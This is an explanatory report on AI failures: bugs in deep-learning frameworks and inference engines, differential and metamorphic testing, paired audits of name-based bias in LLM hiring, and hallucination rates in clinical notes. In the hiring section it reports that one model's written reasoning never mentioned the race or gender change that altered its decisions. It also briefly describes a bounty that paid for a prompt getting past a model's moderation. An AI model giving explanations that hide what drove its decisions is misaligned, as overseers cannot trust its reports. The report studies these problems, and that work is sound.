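Suppose two people each label 65 of 100 bugs as crashes, and their labels agree on 90 bugs. By chance they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or 0.78. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A high kappa means the labels are consistent, though both people may have misread the same discussion in the same way.

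### Two earlier studies

Most programmers build neural networks with a framework, a library of ready-made code for designing and training them. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues studied programs built with three popular frameworks, TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. They read 477 discussions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 582 issues and code changes from GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 items described a problem specific to neural networks. They collected another 226 examples by interviewing 20 researchers and practitioners.

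All 375 examples fell into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, training (the largest), the use of graphics processors, and calls to the framework's functions. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered each of 13 categories out of the 15 in the questionnaire.

The taxonomy leaves out ordinary programming mistakes, which are very common because AI products are mostly ordinary software. In an early check of 100 repairs and bug discussions from GitHub, 97 were not specific to the neural-network framework.

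"Fault" also has a broad meaning in this taxonomy. It includes misused functions, which are code defects; wrong labels, which are data faults; and "not enough training data", where the model may have a functional insufficiency without any mistake to locate. A team that adopts the taxonomy for assurance would need to add a column classifying each entry as a code defect, a data fault or a functional insufficiency.

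Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied bugs in the frameworks themselves. They started with 1,168 closed issues about Keras, which is part of TensorFlow, and confirmed 77 silent bugs as reproducible and repaired. Wrong calculations made up 30% of them, wrong parameter settings 21% and misleading on-screen messages just under 20%. In one case, a programmer set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, to zero partway through a run. The parameter should have stopped changing, but it kept falling from 0.90 to almost zero, and the framework gave no warning.

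Tambon and colleagues surveyed 103 users, and 73% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang a program. They had emailed more than 4,000 people, so those with a grievance may well have been more likely to reply. The answer is still understandable, because a programmer whose model trains badly will normally suspect their own code or data long before they suspect TensorFlow.

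### Bugs in the software that runs language models

Newer studies examine inference engines, the programs that load a trained language model and run it to answer requests. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied five open-source engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They drew a random sample for each engine from 2,488 closed bug reports and removed unsuitable reports, which left 929 bugs. Labelling took more than 500 hours, and agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for causes.

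About 65% of the symptoms were crashes, and 13% were unexpected outputs. Most of the rest were features that didn't work, poor performance and hangs. Only 1% were in the category Liu and colleagues call "silent error", which they limit to internal anomalies that the engine doesn't detect. One example is a converter that turned a broken model file into another broken file without a warning. By Tambon and colleagues' definition, many of the unexpected outputs are silent bugs too.

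Of the bugs that occur while people are installing the engine, 97% cause a crash. Of those that occur once the engine is loading models and answering requests, 55% cause a crash and 18% produce unexpected output instead.

Liu and colleagues then looked at what had made people suspicious in the 102 cases where the text itself was the problem. The text contained garbled characters in 37 cases and was meaningless in 20. In 17 it changed between setups even with all randomness switched off, in 15 it was far too short or never stopped, and in 13 it kept repeating itself. A fluent, plausible but wrong answer shows none of these signs. Someone who receives one has little reason to blame the engine, so defects that produce such answers are probably underreported.

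Knowing the symptom doesn't tell an engineer much about the cause either, even when the cause is certainly in the software:

| Root cause | Crashes | Unexpected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm | 245 | 88 |
| Environment, such as an incompatible chip or library | 237 | 15 |
| Configuration | 153 | 26 |
| Handling of inputs and outputs | 16 | 13 |
| Memory and other resources | 22 | 3 |

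The columns add up to more than the number of bugs because some bugs have several causes. Unexpected output suggests a functional mistake, but about 40% of the entries in that column have other causes. Every bug in the sample is a code defect or something close to one, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a strange answer comes from the model.

In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 44%, was an accuracy regression, in which the text looks fine but the model scores worse on standard tests. Other errors produced gibberish, broken formatting, or different results from different engines.

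One silent defect affected Gemma 3, a Google model. When the model was asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, its output was $29 in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library that developers treat as a reference. In vLLM, the output priced the sandwiches, the chips and the cookies at $15 each and gave a total of $100. The cause was that vLLM applied a sliding window, which restricts a layer of the network to nearby words, to every layer instead of only some of them. Anyone who saw only the vLLM output would conclude that Gemma 3 is bad at arithmetic. Accuracy on one standard test fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the mistake. Anthropic also had trouble with silent defects in its serving software in 2025.

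Gu and colleagues attributed 31% of the root causes to the engine's general machinery, 26% to its implementation of particular models and 25% to kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 70 issues, so some issues probably have more than one label. The remaining 19% came from rounding. One engine kept a running total in BF16, a compact number format with two or three significant digits. A BF16 total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 256, because the next number the format can hold is 258, and 257 rounds back down.

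Gu and colleagues describe the rounding cases as free of logical defects, which is fair because the program adds the right numbers in the right order. For assurance purposes, these cases still belong with the code defects, because an engineer can identify the line that sets the number format, change it, and check that the problem has gone, all without retraining.

The null pointer from the first section is therefore the easy case, because people at least know from the crash to look at the software. A wrong total for a sandwich order could equally come from a defect in the engine, a mistake in the training data or the limits of the model, and people can't tell which from the answer alone.

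### Differential tests and numerical tolerance

Differential testing settled the question for Gemma 3. In this method, an engineer gives the same input to two programs that should behave identically and looks for differences. The engineer doesn't need to know the right answer, because one program serves as the reference, or test oracle, for the other. Developers used this method in about half of the 70 cases that Gu and colleagues analysed.

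Suppose a reference program averages all the numbers it receives, but a faster version mistakenly averages only the last two. Both return 3 for the input 2 and 4. For 9, 1, 2 and 4, the reference returns 4 and the faster version returns 3. Comparing the outputs can therefore reveal the defect only when the input has more than two numbers. Similarly, a team that tested only short prompts could miss a sliding window applied in the wrong layers.

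Exact comparison is too strict, however, because two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Fast engines constantly reorder such sums and use less precise number formats, so the tester has to allow some difference. A single fixed tolerance doesn't work well because normal rounding error varies from one part of a model to another.

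Gu and colleagues solve this by measuring how much rounding error the reference program itself makes. They run the reference twice, once in the coarse format and once in full precision, and calculate

error ratio = ‖target − precise reference‖ / ‖coarse reference − precise reference‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the precise reference gives (1.000, 2.000) and the coarse reference gives (1.003, 2.004), a distance of 0.005. An engine that gives (0.996, 2.003) is also 0.005 away, so its ratio is 1 and its error looks like rounding. An engine that gives (1.030, 2.040) is 0.05 away. Its ratio is 10, which suggests a defect, even though the numbers look almost right.

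The limit for the ratio is 1.5. In tests on correct implementations, 99% of the ratios stayed below 1.41 for every combination of model and engine. In nine reproduced bugs, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to 1,094. The gap between 1.41 and 3.13 is wide, but nine bugs is a small sample.

### How Ekka locates a silent error

Ekka, the system Gu and colleagues built, automates this comparison. It has to find the faulty component as well as the wrong answer, so it compares the numbers that pass between the components of the model along the way:

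1. A language model matches the components of the two programs. This takes some judgement, because vLLM, for instance, combines three calculations that Hugging Face Transformers keeps separate.
2. The language model writes short pieces of code that rearrange the reference's intermediate results so that they line up with the engine's.
3. Ekka calculates the error ratio for each component in the order in which the engine runs them.
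4. It looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high.

If the ratios are 1.0, 6.2, 0.9, 1.1, 17.0, 15.8 and 16.3, the fifth component is suspect. The 6.2 probably comes from misaligned results, because a real error would normally carry over into later components.

Gu and colleagues ran Ekka five times on each of 17 real bugs and let it list three suspected components per run. The list included the faulty component in 80% of runs, and in at least one of the five runs for 15 of the 17 bugs (88%). Two general-purpose coding agents, which received the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the bug, scored 28 and 34 percentage points lower on single runs. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open issues, and the developers confirmed all four, although one of these issues is in the 17-bug test set.

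These figures apply to bugs that suit the method. Gu and colleagues left out 24 candidates, mostly because they needed special hardware or involved models that were too large. Ekka doesn't target the engine's general machinery, the biggest group of causes in their study, and is poorly suited to timing problems and hardware corruption, which leave no stable difference to trace. Even so, its results are good evidence that an engineer can trace many silent errors to a particular component, which nobody could do for a bias spread across millions of parameters.

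The comparison also helps separate model failures from code defects. For the model that invented a CT scan, an engineer can run the same notes through the reference program, with the same parameters and all randomness switched off. If the CT scan still appears, the serving engine is probably not the cause, unless both programs share the same mistake. If it is gone, the engine may still be correct, because a harmless rounding difference can change which word the model picks. The engineer needs to see accuracy drop across many prompts before suspecting a defect.

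Matching answers don't rule out a defect in the training code, either. If a learning-rate bug like the one in Keras spoiled the parameters during training, both engines will load those parameters and make the same errors, so a differential test of the two won't reveal the bug. Fixing the code won't repair the model until somebody retrains it.

### Metamorphic tests

When there is no reference program, a metamorphic test runs one program on two related inputs, or in two related ways. The tester knows how the results should be related without knowing what they should be.

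Frameworks process examples in batches, and one Keras bug made the average loss over a data set depend on how a programmer divided it up, which it shouldn't. With three examples in batches of two and one, and average losses of 10 in the first batch and 9 in the second, Keras reported (10 + 9)/2, or 9.5. The first batch has twice as many examples, so the right figure is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9)/3, or 9.67. Nobody could tell that 9.5 was wrong by looking at it, but a tester who ran the same three examples in a single batch would have got 9.67, and the mismatch would have exposed the defect.

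Saving a model and loading it again shouldn't change its accuracy. Tambon and colleagues describe a toy model whose accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it, because Keras altered the parameters during loading.

The interpretation of a failed metamorphic test depends on where the expected relation comes from. A program should be written so that changing the batch size or reloading the model doesn't change its predictions, so a failure there points to a code defect. The expectation that a model will still recognise a stop sign after a slight rotation comes from what stop signs are. Ordinary training code doesn't guarantee this, so a model can fail the test even when the code is correct.

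### What the issue trackers leave out

All of these studies can cover only problems that someone reported, and they usually cover only those that someone fixed. Liu and colleagues excluded open issues and anything that wasn't a bug in the engine. Tambon and colleagues required a developer to have acknowledged the bug. These rules are sensible for studying code defects, but they exclude most failures that don't come from a faulty line of code. The 65% figure for crashes is a share of reported engine bugs and should not be read as the share of AI failures that come from crashes.

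Humbatova and colleagues measured the gap best, because they used both repositories and interviews. "Wrong tensor shape", a mismatch in the dimensions of the data, came up 21 times on GitHub and Stack Overflow and 5 times in interviews. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in interviews and never in the repositories, and wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once in the repositories. In their survey, 95% of developers had run into problems with training data, more than for any other category. Twenty interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but a researcher who read only the repositories would have missed some of the most familiar ones.

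Studies can also miss repairs. In their study plan, *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects*, Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022) point out that a team can resolve an issue by retraining the model without changing any code or configuration. The plan excludes issues that developers closed without a linked code change, so the study would tend to miss such repairs.

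Programmers leave notes about other problems in the code. In *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*, Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024) studied comments marked "TODO" or "FIXME", in which programmers admit that a solution is makeshift. They found 41 types of these admitted problems specific to neural networks, including doubtful loss functions, which can make a model perform badly without stopping it from running.

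Companies make a similar distinction when they invite outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers which flaws in its products are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). When Google announced a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that it didn't cover jailbreaks, alignment issues or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* also lists hallucinations among the exclusions. Google said that a vulnerability programme was the wrong format for problems with content, though it still wanted to hear about them.

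These bounty programmes are for security problems, and they would also reject many ordinary code defects, such as a misspelled menu. So the exclusions don't show that the companies consider a hallucination harmless, or even that they don't consider it a fault. But because of the exclusions, a researcher who counted bounty reports would find very few model failures.

The line has become less strict in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* still excludes jailbreaks in general, but it may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition nearly defines a code defect. OpenAI has also paid for model outputs themselves. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat without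 triggering moderation. The rules defined failure exactly in advance, so the judges had a test oracle, which someone reporting a doubtful diagnosis or an unfair shortlist usually lacks.

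## Experiments on biased hiring recommendations

Someone who suspects that a hiring model treated them unfairly usually has no correct answer to compare its decision with. Researchers avoid this problem with a paired audit. They submit the same résumé under two different names and check whether the decision changes. This is a metamorphic test, because the tester only needs to know that the two decisions should match. Economists first used the method on human employers, by sending out fictitious job applications.

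### How a paired audit works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen language models in four steps:

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they made up four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
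3. They showed the model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They compared the share of "yes" answers for the two sets of names across all 24,024 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs. In the other 94% of pairs, the model gave both candidates the same answer.

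An ordinary unit test, which checks one small piece of behaviour, would probably miss this bias. If an engineer tested one applicant under two names, the test would pass 94% of the time, and ten randomly chosen pairs would all pass about 55% of the time. About a third of failing pairs would favour the Black candidate, so an engineer who saw one failure might get the direction of the bias wrong. Treating every changed answer as a failure doesn't work either, because each of the newer models changed its answer in at least 547 pairs, including the models with no measurable gap overall.

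Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the names. Gao and colleagues set randomness to zero and treated each answer as fixed. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used the same setting, but when they removed the names and sent the models pairs of identical prompts, 17% of the pairs still got different scores. Rounding in the serving software is a plausible cause. Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so the evidence of bias lies in the imbalance over many pairs. McNemar's test measures it:

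χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo's value is about 186.

A code defect can also cause an imbalance, like the misread dates in the first section. If the program that reads résumés drops everything after an apostrophe, it loses most of the résumé of an applicant named O'Brien, and the audit shows a bias against Irish names. An engineer could find the source by giving the model the full text directly and checking whether the gap disappears.

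### What the selection ratio and z establish

To check a live system, a company often starts with the decisions the system has already made. Suppose the model selected 60 of 200 applicants (30%) from one group and 42 of 200 (21%) from another. The selection ratio is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) traces this rule to guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and stresses that it is only a rule of thumb, which may not suit Europe.

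The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. For that, the company can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and p is the rate for everyone together, here 102/400. This gives 0.09/0.0436, or about 2.06. If both groups really had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. The two measures can easily disagree:

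| First group selected | Second group selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 | 5,400 of 20,000 | 0.90 | 6.65 |

The small company fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance, while the large one passes with a gap that is almost certainly real. The ratio also depends on how selective the company is. Selection rates of 90% and 81% give a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold, yet the second group's rejection rate is nearly double the first's (19% against 10%).

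Neither number establishes bias, because the two groups of real applicants may differ in their qualifications, and no imperfect model can meet every reasonable fairness requirement when they do. A paired audit removes the difference in qualifications by submitting the same résumés under both names. If 200 résumés produced 60 selections under one name and 42 under the other, only the name could explain a reliable difference. The company should then use McNemar's test, where the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed with the name. If 22 changed one way and 4 the other, χ² would be 11.1, but with 40 and 22 it would be 4.7, although the selection ratio is the same.

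Auditors who run many tests need a stricter significance threshold. Testing fourteen fair models at a 5% threshold gives about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Two of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found, in Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Which group the models favour

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early audit, found a strong preference for White names. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They put names on 554 résumés and picked the 10% that best matched each of 571 job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. When only men's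 names were compared, White names did better in every test.

This result depended heavily on the choice of names. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Part of the apparent racial preference may have been a preference for familiar names. An engineer needs to know this to repair the model, though it makes no difference to an applicant with an unfamiliar name.

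Most of the newer audits found bias in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists found when they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. But Gao and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the twelve models they tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though their older generation consists of one model.

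Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found that whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and they scored higher even for fit with Japanese workplace culture. The gap is small but could decide between closely matched applicants.

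Other results don't fit this pattern. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by name, but when a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. In an audit that always put the Black candidate second, this order effect would look like racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in an advertisement. When the advertisement contained "coded-exclusion" language, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, at about 6.8 out of 10, whereas gender made almost no difference. Rating an advertisement is a different task from screening candidates, so this result doesn't contradict the other audits, but it does show how much the wording matters.

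A common explanation for the reversal is that post-training overcorrected for older prejudices. Gao et al. and Hoffstedde et al. both consider this plausible, but neither audit could test it because that would require comparing versions of a model with and without the relevant training. A company using these models can't rely on an old audit once the model changes. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points favoring White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points favoring Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to roughly zero in GPT-5.4-mini.

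### Removing names

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested the obvious fix, removing the names. They used a filter to replace the name on each résumé with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was bound to happen because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so the filter made the prompts identical. The experiment therefore shows that the models inferred the candidate's gender from the name, but not how well the filter would work on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender.

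Résumés contain many clues, called proxies, that a model can use in place of information that someone removed. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered" in their résumés, while men more often used "repaired" and "competed". *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool learned to penalise the word "women's".

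Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by adding membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or a particular education, but the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

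The name filter also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés, apparently because the placeholder set off the model's safety filter. The name filter had found every name, so a team that tested it alone would not have known that these applicants would get no score.

### Telling the model to be fair

A company can also instruct the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. These nearly eliminated the bias when the prompts were simple. But the bias returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2% to 11%. Gaps of 6–9% appeared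 for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity slogans from the text of Meta's page, so the slogans probably did not cause them. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that passes an audit can therefore stop working when someone in another department edits the prompt.

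The Japanese audit is consistent with this. Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced the advantage for women from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

A reviewer also can't rely on the model's explanation, which, unlike a stack trace, may leave out what changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

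### Changing the model's internal representations

The most successful repair in these experiments works inside the model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about White people and for text about Black people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction that represents race. They found one for gender in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, they then change every activation v to

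v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the averages along the race direction are 3 for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so b is 2. A candidate at 2.8 and a candidate at 1.1 both move to 2, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

In the four open models they tested, this kept the gaps below 2.5% in every realistic setting, including the one with the colleges. It also reduced the models' general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models.

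An engineer can switch this repair on and off without retraining the model, somewhat like a software patch, but nobody has found a faulty line of code for it to correct. The edit suppresses only the information that lies along the chosen directions. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two genders, so their results provide no assurance about bias by age or disability. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its activations.

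### Reweighting the training data

Developers can also retrain the model with extra weight on some examples. Neither Hoffstedde and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks tested this, since both worked with finished models, but the example from the first section shows how it would work. Training there led to 60 errors in each group rather than 99 in the large group and 30 in the small one, because the total was lower (120 rather than 129). If each error in the small group counts double, the totals become 180 and 159, so training leads to the second result, with 30 fewer errors in the small group and 39 more in the large one. Any weight above 1.3 on the small group's errors is enough to cause this change.

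Giving women's examples more weight works only if the labels are correct. If the labels reflect past recruiters' prejudice against women, the extra weight strengthens that prejudice in the model. The right weights can also change when the mix of applicants changes.

Developers also need to know what group each person belongs to, and this can conflict with privacy. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later wanted to measure gender bias there, they had to infer the missing genders from first names.

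### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Many companies have a person review the model's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2025 with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

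Without recommendations, participants showed no significant preference. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for a high-status job, the estimated chance that participants would choose mostly White candidates was 90%. When it recommended only non-White candidates, the chance was 9%. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the recommendations. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make choices less stereotypical, by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

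Professional recruiters did better in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers, the first of whom works for Jobindex, studied 58,765 vacancies for which a program had recommended candidates. They calculated how often women were selected relative to men, given the numbers of each in the database, so that 1 means parity:

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations | 0.70 |
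| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used both the list and their own searches | 0.85 |

The recruiters evidently corrected part of the imbalance, even though Jobindex hides names and photographs from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the program may have learned its preference from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see both.

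Two features of the data weaken these comparisons. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the 0.81 and the 0.85 may come from different kinds of vacancy. The ratios also count everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the job, so a run of vacancies in male-dominated trades would lower them even without any bias. The mix of vacancies can't fully explain the ratios, though, because men were also over-represented among the contacted candidates within 85% of job categories.

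The two studies don't really contradict each other. The Danish recruiters were professionals who contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could search the database themselves, whereas the American participants had four minutes and five résumés. A company that gives its reviewers a short list and a tight deadline is closer to the American experiment. It shouldn't count human review as a safeguard until it has measured whether reviewers ever overrule the model.

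### How far artificial audits can be trusted

A fair criticism is that most of these experiments involved no real job applicants. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the title, employer, location and date of each vacancy. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and Hoffstedde and colleagues used a language model to convert American résumés into Japanese ones. Real systems also combine the model with screening rules and permissions, so Roy and colleagues argue for auditing the configured system instead of the model alone.

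Researchers use artificial audits partly because they often have no alternative. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the experiment with human reviewers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible". Artificial audits also control for factors that field data can't. At Jobindex, nobody can be sure how much of the gap comes from the program and how much from the mix of vacancies, whereas a paired audit isolates the effect of a name.

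However, the objection is right about the size of the gap. A few sentences about an employer can raise it from 2% to 11%, so no laboratory figure reliably estimates the gap in a deployed product. For the same reason, an audit that finds no bias with simple prompts is weak evidence that the same model will be fair in use.

The choice of comparison also limits what an audit can find. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names to represent eight combinations of race and gender, and treats these groups as what a name signals rather than who a person is. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes résumés with no name. One model gave a weak résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none, a penalty that a comparison between Black and White names could easily miss. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether a model favors résumés it wrote itself,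 a bias unrelated to names.

The most serious gap is that a paired audit can miss the bias in the first section's hiring model, which rejected people who had taken time off to raise children. The model may well reject a résumé with such a break whether it has a man's name or a woman's name on it, so it would pass the audit while turning away mostly women. To find this bias, the company has to compare men's and women's selection rates among its real applicants, then check whether people who took a break do the job any worse.

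## Experiments on hallucinated medical answers

Researchers can usually check a medical answer against a patient's record or published evidence, so they can count hallucinations directly. But the count depends on decisions they make before the experiment starts, and published rates range from under 2% to over 80%.

### How to count a hallucination

Suppose a model gives a ten-sentence answer with two claims per sentence, and one of the twenty claims is false. Depending on the unit, the hallucination rate is 100% of answers, 10% of sentences or 5% of claims. Besides choosing a unit, researchers need a reference to compare the answer with, clinicians to grade it, and a scale for how much each error matters.

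Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, set all of this out for one task, in which GPT-4 wrote a doctor's notes from the transcript of a primary-care consultation:

1. GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 transcripts. The researchers ran 18 experiments of this kind, mostly with different prompts or workflows, for a total of 450 notes.
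2. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript. A sentence that the transcript didn't support was a hallucination.
3. They also looked for anything clinically relevant in the transcript that was missing from the note. That was an omission.
4. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when nobody corrected it.
5. Where the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

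The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The average note had 29 sentences, so a doctor reading whole notes would encounter, on average, one hallucination every 2.4 notes and a major one every 5.4.

The two rates also have different denominators. There were 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, so omissions were about nine times as common, although the ratio between the percentages is little more than two to one. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 16.7%), but omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

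Notes are checked strictly against the transcript. If the doctor looked at the patient's ankles without commenting on them, a note that records "no ankle swelling" would count as a hallucination even if it were true.

Asgari and colleagues also graded the possible harm from the major errors. Their scale combines the severity of the injury with the number of patients affected, so one death ranks as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic".

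Clinicians often disagree about severity. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors, such as a wrong dose, in model answers and had two clinical reviewers assess each of 117 cases. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed in 69.2% of cases, but they would have agreed in 68.4% by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.03. Kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in one category, as they should here, since the errors were meant to be serious. Even so, the reviewers thought most of the errors mattered but agreed little about which ones did.

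### Changing the prompt

Asgari and colleagues used the same counts to improve their product. One revised prompt told GPT-4 to include all important negatives, such as "no fever", and to write "unknown" if the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The drop in hallucinations could easily be luck, because five errors would split at least this unevenly 38% of the time even if the prompts were equally good.

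Having GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. Those 54 hallucinations are 28% of the study's total. The 1.47% rate is therefore an average over good and bad setups, all using one model that is now old, and no actual product had that rate.

### Invention, omission and faulty reasoning

Of the 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The rest got the context or a cause wrong. Fabrications and negations put false or unsupported sentences in the note, which a reader can find by comparing the note with the transcript.

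If a note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be correct. Counting only false statements would miss this error, so it helps when studies report hallucinations and omissions separately, as *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* does for stroke treatment. Splitting the work between several cooperating model instances reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

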